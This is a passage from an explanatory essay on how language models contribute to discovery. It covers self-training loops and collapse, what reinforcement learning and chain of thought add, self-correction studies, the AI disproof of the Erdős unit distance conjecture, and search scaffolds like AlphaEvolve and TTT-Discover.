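where α and β are now the rates at which solving and selecting improve. Improvement depends on E, which grows with the gap G = U_s − U_v and is roughly kG − b for some constants k and b. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up with the selector. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving gives

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) × e^(−k(α − β)t),

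where G₀ is the gap at the start. The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and the solver's uncertainty ends at

U_s(0) − (G₀ − b/k) × α/(α − β).

Suppose b is zero, the solver starts at 1.0 and the selector starts at 0.6. If the selector does not improve, the solver ends at 0.6. If the selector improves a quarter as fast as the solver, both end at about 0.47. A closed loop can therefore improve the solver beyond the model's original judgement, but only as far as that judgement improves during training.

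Sun and colleagues found that the curves of several models followed the exponential pattern. They chose the equations to describe the observed behaviour rather than deriving them from how training works, and many processes that level off would produce similar curves. The equations also track a model's confidence, which can rise even when its answer is wrong.

AlphaGo Zero avoided an early plateau for two reasons. Improving the network also improved the search, so the search kept finding better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network could keep learning from them. The results of the games it played against itself also corrected the network's estimates of which player would win.

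In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared closed loops with training on true answers. Their puzzles describe people who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. The model must work out who is who from their statements. The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters. It judged each of its own solutions several times, discarded those it was unsure about, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted over the ones it had rejected.

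| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own judgement, one round | 40.7% |
| Own judgement, with feedback and revision | 42.2% |
| Own judgement, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own judgement, easier puzzles first | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 46.6% |
| True answers, best result | 53.3% |

The closed loops helped, but additional rounds brought little. The three-round result was also the best of several settings. Two settings with stricter selection in the third round solved 42.5% and 40.4% of the puzzles, less than the best two-round result of 43.3%, though differences this small could be chance. When one round of self-judgement was followed by a round using true answers, the share solved rose to 53.2%. The contrast was larger on hard puzzles with six to eight people, where one round of self-judgement raised the share solved from 10.3% to 17.5% and the round using true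 answers raised it to 30.2%.

A larger Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, nearly closed the gap. It solved 52.8% of the puzzles after training with its own feedback and revisions, compared with 53.6% after training on true answers. A capable model can almost replace an answer key here because the puzzle contains everything needed to check a solution, and the model can test the solution against each statement in turn. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, Qi and colleagues found that self-judgement brought modest gains and sometimes made results worse.

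In these experiments, the puzzles came from outside the loop. Some systems also invent their own tasks, so one model acts as proposer, solver and verifier. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such self-play lasts only while each round adds information the model can learn. Among the systems it lists as failing to do this, one had a proposer that drifted towards tasks whose output equals the input, and two others peaked early and then got worse.

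Learnable information depends on the learner as well as the data. Liu and colleagues measure it by looking for the shortest description of a data set that consists of a model plus the details the model fails to predict. The length of the model measures the learnable information, and the remaining details look like noise. A list of even numbers needs only a very short model, so there is little to learn from it. A list of random digits is all noise. A set of difficult theorems has plenty of structure, but it may still look like noise to a small model. A proposer has to keep finding tasks that are neither trivial nor noise to the solver, which becomes harder as the solver improves.

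Liu and colleagues recommend letting the proposer and verifier improve along with the solver, giving the model more computing power as the tasks get harder, and bringing in outside information. Outside information is not always necessary. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go, because they already determine which moves are good, although computing those moves is difficult. As with Gwern's loop, this holds for mathematics but not for medicine.

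### Collapse, and what filtering changes

A model that trains on its own output without any selection can get worse from round to round, which researchers call model collapse. This happens partly because a sample can leave out rare things. Suppose one fact makes up one in 1,000 of a model's statements, and a new model learns only from 1,000 statements sampled from the old one. There is a 37% chance that the fact never appears in the sample, in which case the new model cannot learn it. If this process repeats and each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the chance that the fact has vanished rises to about 84% after ten rounds. Mistakes in the output also become training data for later models.

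The same sampling can help a model if wrong answers are removed before training. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's answers to a problem is right, and an exact checker keeps only the right ones. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one right answer, and the next model will train only on right answers. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reliable verifier prevented collapse.

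How much a model gains from training on its own attempts depends largely on whether the filter keeps rare, good answers. An exact checker accepts any valid proof, however unusual, but a model judging its own proofs may reject the unusual ones. Filtering then removes them sooner than they would have disappeared by chance.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an outside check determines which of the model's attempts are rewarded. Because the model writes every attempt itself, the training may only make it better at finding answers it could already find. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many tries at each problem and comparing the results before and after training.

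The table shows one of their experiments, in which a model with seven billion parameters trained on competition mathematics. The figures are for problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Right on one try | At least one right in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on one try but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming and in problems that include pictures. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 with many tries. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

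Training can raise a model's success rate on one try and lower it over many tries if it concentrates on the problems that the model sometimes solves. Suppose that a base model has a 10% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another, and that training changes these to 60% and 0.1%. The average on one try rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 tries at each problem, the base model would solve 96% of such problems on average, and the trained model only 61%.

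This matters for discovery because a search may use thousands of tries, but the training is still useful. Raising the chance of a right answer from one in 10,000 to one in 100 cuts the average number of tries needed from 10,000 to 100. Finding an old answer more often and finding a new one also differ only in degree, since a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. If training raises an answer's probability from 10^-20 to one half, the answer is effectively new.

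Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared which questions each model solved before and after reinforcement learning. They mostly allowed many tries per question, up to 16,384 on some tasks. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. Every model they tested lost more questions than it gained, which is why they compare the starting model to a leash.

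Some of these gains and losses must be luck. If a model has a one in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each try, it will solve it at least once in 8,192 tries about 63% of the time, so if the same model is run twice, one run will solve the question and the other won't nearly half the time. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, and the losses were more than three times as common.

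On some tasks, the starting model's abilities limited the trained model less. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained ProRL model stayed ahead even with the most tries Wu and colleagues allowed. On a fourth, graph colouring, training raised success on one try from 12% to 96%, although both versions solved every puzzle with 2,048 tries. ProRL argues that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities in areas where the starting model is weak, and that mathematics gives a misleading picture because these models have already trained on so much of it. The figures partly support this. Of the 48 questions gained, 39 were outside mathematics, but so were 113 of the 175 lost. A weaker starting model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, gained many more mathematics questions (83) but lost 104.

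In two studies, models could solve more problems after training on solutions from another source. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked solutions. On a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, the starting model solved 63% within 256 tries. Imitation raised this to 67%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 55%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model could solve more problems after imitating a stronger one. Solutions from another source can contain steps that the model would hardly ever try, but no such solutions exist for a discovery that nobody has made yet.

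### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Comparisons that allow many tries usually check only the final answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this kind of luck explains why base models seem to catch up with trained ones. They counted an answer only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024.

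They also explain how a reward for right answers can teach correct reasoning. The arithmetic is the same as for noisy rewards in GRPO, with correct and faulty reasoning in place of right and wrong answers. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to a right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, and that one attempt in ten uses correct reasoning. Two thirds of the rewarded attempts then use faulty reasoning. But before the method rescales the rewards, attempts with correct reasoning receive on average 0.63 more than the group's mean reward, and those with faulty reasoning 0.07 less. Training therefore favours correct reasoning without checking it. If no attempt uses correct reasoning, however, training has none to favour, so the argument does not show that a model can learn a way of reasoning it never tries.

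Guessing probably doesn't fully explain the crossovers. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one correct solution for 24 of 25. They found the same for five of the six hardest AIME problems, after removing those that were easy to guess. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. Wen and colleagues checked their model judge by hand, but with 1,024 tries even occasional mistakes by the judge could change the result. Their correction probably matters most for hard problems with short answers. A search that uses Lean would not need it, since Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step.

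### The few words that training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in an answer where reinforcement learning makes a difference. On 120 AIME problems, they compared a four-billion-parameter base model's first choice for each word or piece of a word with that of its trained version. The base model wrote the answer as usual, except that they inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two differed.

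| Method | Right on one try | At least one right in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model's first choice at disagreements, after "Alright" | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

When the trained model supplied about 4% of the text and the base model wrote the rest, this recovered about 90% of the improvement in first-try success. Starting the answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered about a third. Most of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and a few were words such as "Wait" that often come before the trained model checks its work. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places reduced its success rate to 4.5%. So training had taught the model which word to use at a particular point,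 and simple rules could not reproduce that.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sharpening alone could account for the improvement, using a method designed to sample answers as if their probabilities had been raised to the fourth power (β = 1/3 in the earlier formula). On easier mathematics problems, this raised the base model's success rate from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On the AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain over taking the most probable word each time. The method had trouble with long answers, so this is an imperfect test of sharpening, but it suggests that the model learned something from the outside check that it could not have learned from its own confidence.

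With 256 tries, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's improvement over the trained model was statistically significant, but its improvement over the base model fell just short of significance. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be partly separable from the useful choices a model learns. But one changed word can redirect everything after it, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, so some of the benefit may come from longer reasoning. The combination also ran two models at once, so each try required more computation.

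### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with between one and 32 billion parameters, often trained for only a few hundred steps. The leading laboratories train much larger models for much longer and publish little about how they do it. Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually allow a model to surpass its base model. In one of their tests, increasing the number of attempts at each training problem from eight to 32 slightly improved the trained model's results when it was given many tries, but not enough to match the base model.

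Longer training did not always help. In a study by Wu and colleagues, a small model's coverage of one set of competition problems fell from 88% to 80% over 300 training steps. The larger models in the study lost far fewer questions than the small ones, but they also gained few, and they differed in training as well as size. Extending either trend to a frontier system would be risky.

The problems may matter more than the size of the models. Competition problems have fairly short solutions, and with enough tries a base model already solves most of the easier ones. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the model with seven billion parameters solved 96% of one standard set within 256 tries before any reinforcement learning, so almost no unsolved problems in that set were left for training to add.

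In a long proof, improvements at each step multiply. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million tries. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate at each step to 90%, it will complete the proof about 12% of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore lead to new results even if, as Yue and colleagues argue, it mostly makes existing skills more reliable.

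Training on its own attempts would not help a model with a proof that needs one idea it almost never has, but a search with much more computing power might. Once a search has found the idea and a check has confirmed it, training can make the model produce it more often. The next rare idea can then build on it, much as AlphaGo Zero improved a little in each round.

Recent discoveries in mathematics cannot show how much of this happens in practice, because the decisive step in a new proof could have come from the base model, the training or the search. A laboratory could find out by testing a frontier model on the same open problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the same checker and number of tries.

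## What chain-of-thought reasoning adds

A model can also search within a single answer by using a chain of thought to work through a calculation, try an approach and abandon it, or look for mistakes before giving a result. Reinforcement learning has made these chains longer, but part of their benefit comes from the structure of the network.

### Why writing adds steps

Almost all language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. To choose a token, the network runs through its layers once, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. A single pass can therefore perform only a fixed number of steps that depend on one another.

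Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and a model has to work out where each cup ends up. Following 1,000 shuffles one by one takes 1,000 steps. A faster way is to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million, so a long enough list still needs more rounds than the network has layers. But if the model writes down the positions after each shuffle, each pass handles just one shuffle, and the length of the list is limited only by how much the model can write.

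Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that what the written steps add depends on how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the question.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| About log n | At most a little more, and perhaps nothing useful |
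| About n | Anything that requires reading the question once with a fixed amount of memory, such as following the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

If a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can solve a problem in t steps, a transformer can solve it with t written steps. A transformer with t written steps can do no more than a Turing machine can in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The length of a chain of thought therefore works much like running time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on this length can carry out any computation.

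The limit on transformers without written steps depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture that no fixed number of parallel rounds is enough for problems like the cups. The proofs also use a simplified transformer, and they establish what some setting of its internal numbers can compute, not what training will find. Written steps do not remove the need for good guesses, because although a computer can check a proof in polynomial time, nobody knows a method that always finds a short proof that quickly when one exists.

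*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible shuffles. Small transformers that wrote down each intermediate result solved it at every length, up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased these results before the models answered, accuracy fell to one in 60, the same as random guessing.

They also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. This fits the theory, in which the model needs the chain to work out the answer and can then read it off the finished text. But the drop may overstate how much these problems need written steps, because the models had learned to rely on a chain.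 A model trained to answer directly might have done better.

### What reasoning can and cannot supply

The simplest use of reasoning in discovery is to derive the consequences of known facts. Reasoning helps a model recall facts, and once the model has written two of them down, it can combine them and use the result in the next step. Most new theorems follow from known facts in this way.

A chain of thought also lets a model abandon an approach and use what it learned from the failure, which it can't do across separate samples. Suppose one of ten approaches works. Picking approaches at random takes ten tries on average, and never repeating one reduces this to 5.5. The reduction is much larger if each failure also rules out other approaches. If it eliminates half of those remaining, ten tries are enough to narrow 1,000 approaches down to about one. But a long chain can also keep a model close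 to a bad early idea, as in the exploration games where GPT-5 often did better with several fresh starts.

Third, a model can use chain-of-thought reasoning to check its work by substituting a solution back into the equation, testing a general claim on a small case, or repeating a calculation by another method.

No amount of reasoning can give a model an observation that doesn't follow from the information it already has. If two theories fit that information equally well, the model can work out where their predictions differ, and so which experiment to run, but not how the experiment will turn out.

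### Whether models can correct themselves

Longer reasoning brings more chances for mistakes, and early language models were poor at catching their own. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, recount an influential finding by Jie Huang and colleagues that models mostly could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to could make their answers worse. Simple arithmetic explains how that can happen. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and on review it fixes 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains six percentage points and loses seven. In general, if a share a of the answers is right at first, the review changes accuracy by

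(1 − a)y − ax,

where y is the share of wrong answers that it fixes and x is the share of right answers that it spoils. The more often a model is right to begin with, the more careful its review has to be. Chen, Wang and Qu found that almost all the newer systems in their survey base corrections on something outside the model, such as the result of running a program.

A model's second answer may be better than its first only because of luck. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated the benefit of feedback from the benefit of trying again. They tested 13 open-weight models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. A "student" model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and an automatic verifier ended the run once an answer was right. In the simplest version, the student saw its recent attempts but received no comments on them.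 In the others, either the student or a separate "teacher" model wrote feedback after each failure.

The table shows the share of problems solved within ten attempts.

| Problems | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
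| Grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Retrying without feedback produced about half of the improvement that students made with their best teacher. Compared with retrying alone, students' own feedback added 0.6 to 8.7 percentage points, and their best teacher's feedback added 9.6 to 16.6. The verifier also made self-correction look easier than it is, because students never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

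The best-teacher results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the strongest available teacher for each student. A stronger teacher may also have been able to solve the problem itself and steer the student towards the answer. Nobody can do that for an open problem, so the situation of a model working on one is closer to the middle column of the table, and the model doesn't even have a verifier to determine when it should stop unless someone provides one.

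Feedback can fail because it is poor or because the model does not use it well. To isolate the second problem, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, made the feedback nearly ideal. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer and, for some tests, a worked solution. It explained what was wrong without revealing the answer, and the model solving the problem could try ten times.

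Detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on AIME problems to 73.3%, which was 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. The best models, including Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning, fell 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on difficult science questions. For the strongest solver, most of the remaining errors came from failing to act on clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options. Jiang and colleagues tried to prevent this repetition, which helped but did not close the gap. They found no support for overconfidence or unfamiliar subject matter as the cause of the gap.

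The newer open models that Cupiał and colleagues tested still varied widely in how well they used feedback. Improvement depended much more on the choice of student than on the choice of teacher. GPT-OSS-120B began ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four kinds of problem, but Gemma usually improved much more and finished ahead. Solving problems and using corrections are therefore partly separate skills. The experiment did not measure how well a perfect user of feedback would have done, so we can't tell from it whether the shortfall that Jiang and colleagues found has shrunk. Neither group tested the leading closed models of 2026, which may be considerably better at both solving problems and using feedback.

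### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

The best public example of a discovery through long reasoning is in geometry. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. With a spacing of one fifth it has 12, because 3² + 4² = 5², so a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away. With the best choice of spacing, Erdős got about

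n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs for some constant c. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly more than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts came to agree.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

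The proof starts by treating the grid point a steps across and b steps up as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the diagonal step of length one from the grid above. Each additional prime that factors this way adds a choice between two factors, so more primes give more steps of length one. But more primes also require a finer grid with more points, which is why Erdős's gain was so small.

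The model kept the set of primes fixed and made the number system larger instead. In a system of size f, each of t suitable primes breaks into f pairs of factors, which gives 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from every pair. Some of these choices are unusable, but the loss is at most a factor of H^f for some fixed H. The number of steps of length one is then at least

(2^t / H)^f = e^(γf), where γ = t ln 2 − ln H.

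The numbers in this system form a grid in many dimensions. The proof takes a bounded piece of the grid and projects it onto the plane in a way that keeps these steps one unit long. For some fixed B, the piece has at most e^(Bf) points, and each point has on average at least e^(γf/2) others at distance one. Both quantities grow exponentially with f, so the number of neighbours grows at least as fast as a fixed power of n. The number of pairs is therefore at least

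½ n^(1 + γ/(2B)).

All this requires number systems of unlimited size in which the same primes keep breaking up and γ stays above zero. To show that they exist, the model used infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of ever larger number systems. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had proved in the 1960s that such towers exist, and Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire had later shown how to control the primes in them. The count of usable choices resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The new step was to use these tools on a problem about distances.

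Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and several of them explain why people had missed it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom points out that someone would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, persist with larger number systems, and know the right part of number theory. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the number systems grow, but found the idea daunting because it "consumes much time and frequently doesn't work out".

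There was also no partial feedback to lead people to the idea. Will Sawin explains that the natural extension of Erdős's method gives the same bound for every fixed number system. Trying larger systems one at a time would therefore have shown no progress, and a score-guided search like FunSearch would have had little feedback to follow.

According to Arul Shankar, most of the model's chain of thought was an attempt to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, and once it reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof methodically. A long chain of thought makes it possible to explore and abandon ideas in this way. But Smithsonian magazine reports that OpenAI published only a "rewritten summary" of the chain, so it is hard to tell from the public record how many dead ends the model hit or which steps it checked.

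Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert find it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no answers, there are 2^k possible sets, so ten answers give about 1,000 possibilities and 40 give about a trillion. Gowers suspects that the model's disproof needed only a few hints, such as to look for a counterexample and to generalise the grid. He was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea. A later result supports his guess about the hints. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that GPT-5.5, already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture when a mathematician gave it a small hint.

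### What was checked, and when

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reports that the model received an AI-written problem statement that asked for a full proof or a full disproof and ruled out partial results. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no scaffold to search through proof strategies, and the problem came from a collection of problems by Erdős. The model produced the whole argument in one go, and OpenAI describes no outside check before that point.

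An AI grading pipeline then rated the solution as very likely correct. People at OpenAI examined it next, including Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who verified it according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Outside mathematicians examined it after that. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later computer-checked version with 14,831 lines of Lean, which assumes two earlier theorems about towers.

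A model with no outside verifier to guide it can find a proof that experts had missed for 80 years. It may have learned to do this from training with verifiers, but during the attempt it had to work out for itself which ideas were promising and which steps were sound. OpenAI later ran the model on the problem repeatedly, and Understanding AI reports that it succeeded about half the time with the largest token budget, so the original success was not simply luck.

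Such a high success rate on one problem is weak evidence that the model's next proof will be right. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that the public doesn't see all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people than to be right. If a model solves very few of the problems it tries, even a grader that accepts only 1% of wrong proofs can pass more wrong proofs than right ones. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many problems were in its collection or how many wrong proofs its grading pipeline accepted.

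Human checking also improved the result. The model had shown only that some δ above zero exists. Alon and colleagues used their simplified proof to calculate the first explicit value, about 6 × 10^-38. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) then raised it to 0.014 with a much better argument. Bloom, Sawin and others later used similar methods to settle another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom said that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

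## What scaffolding adds

A scaffold can continue a search long after a single chain of thought would have ended. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one answer, but other discoveries took thousands of answers. In those cases, a program scored each answer and chose which ones to show the model next.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) describes FunSearch, its 2023 system, as the first demonstration that language models could help discover provably correct new knowledge on an open scientific problem. FunSearch could change only one function of 10 to 20 lines, and each check had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. It needed millions of samples from a small model, and using a larger model did not improve the results.

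Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change programs of hundreds of lines and run checks for hours on many processors. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report that thousands of samples are enough and that better models give better results. To start a search, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains, a person supplies a description of the problem, a first program that may be very poor, and an evaluation function that gives any program one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

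1. The scaffold picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. The model writes a change to the parent, usually as passages of code to replace.
4. The scaffold applies the change and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

A model that builds on scored programs can keep partial progress, as in the earlier example where checking each of 20 steps cut the search from 10^20 tries to 200. AlphaEvolve's best-known result took 15 successive changes to a program, and a model would hardly ever make all 15 at once.

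AlphaEvolve can also run short tests before long ones. If a full test takes an hour and a one-minute test removes 90% of the programs, checking 100 programs takes less than 12 hours instead of 100.

The database keeps the search broad. If it held only the highest-scoring programs, they might soon be near-copies of one another. AlphaEvolve borrows two ideas from older evolutionary algorithms to prevent this. It divides the programs into "islands" that mostly develop separately, and it groups programs by their features and keeps the best in each group, so an unusual program can survive with a lower score. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that when such a database is full, the scaffold deletes programs that rank low on measures such as score and diversity. AlphaEvolve also uses two models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

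AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49 and extends to larger matrices. For matrices of complex numbers, nobody improved on 49 for 56 years, until AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. In many cases the model wrote a search program rather than the construction itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. Early programs made large gains from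 poor starting points, and later ones made fine adjustments.

The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to express them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev et al., 2025), a later study with both of them, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and rediscovered the best known solution in most cases.

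Researchers remove parts of the scaffold one at a time to find out which ones matter. When Novikov and colleagues made AlphaEvolve start from the same program every time, or removed the background information from its prompts, results got worse on both problems they tested. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system of the same kind, a simpler version of the evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one at packing 26 circles into a square. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a step in which the system looks for relevant research before it proposes a change. This raised the best score from 2.735 to 2.981 on a circle-packing task, and from 0.797 to 0.815 on a task about predicting the properties of molecules, where the starting program had scored 0.791.

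In these systems, the model usually has to propose each change in a single response, so it cannot test ideas first. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead lets the model run its own experiments between scored attempts.

### Training a model on one problem

AlphaEvolve's models do not change during a search, so an attempt can influence later ones only through the prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on its attempts at the single problem it is trying to solve. It runs the open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 rounds of 512 attempts, or 25,600 in total, for about $500.

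Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts from the same starting program, and β controls how much the best scores count. Suppose one approach always scores 5, while another scores 10 once in 100 attempts and 4 the rest of the time. The averages are 5 and 4.06, so ordinary training would favour the reliable approach. With β at 2, J is 10 for the reliable approach and 15.4 for the risky one. TTT-Discover adjusts β as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one leaves little to learn from once improvements become small.

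The scaffold also has to choose which earlier solution each group of attempts will build on. It adapts a rule from Go programs and picks solutions with a high value of

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n).

Q is the best score the search has reached from that solution, and P is higher for solutions that rank higher. n counts how often the search has built on the solution or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the search also builds on solutions it has rarely used.

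One test was a problem that Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that when every number in B is subtracted from every number in A, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, but with {1, 4} and {2, 3} no difference occurs more than once. As n grows, the smallest possible count divided by n approaches a constant that nobody knows exactly. A curve that describes how densely A fills each part of the range gives a proven upper limit on the constant, which a computer can calculate directly.

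The second test was to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for an operation used in AlphaFold. The third was to improve a program that removes noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. The table compares TTT-Discover with 25,600 separate attempts by the same model and with OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, also using that model.

| Task | Best human result | Separate attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
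|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's constant, upper limit (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| Kernel on an H100 processor, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | not reported | 1,161 |
| Single-cell score, blood cells (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Single-cell score, mouse lung (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

On Erdős's problem, AlphaEvolve lowered the human record by 3 millionths, to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it by another 48 millionths. Separate attempts alone had already achieved 18 of those 48. The best lower bound before these systems was 0.379005, so TTT-Discover closed about 2.5% of the gap that AlphaEvolve had left. On the single-cell task, OpenEvolve achieved most of the improvement without training the model, even though a length limit cut off many of its answers.

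Training mattered far more for the kernel. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the system and recorded the fastest kernel from each run, as measured by their own timer.

| Training | Builds on earlier programs | Fastest kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| For the best scores | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| For the average score | Yes | 1,986 |
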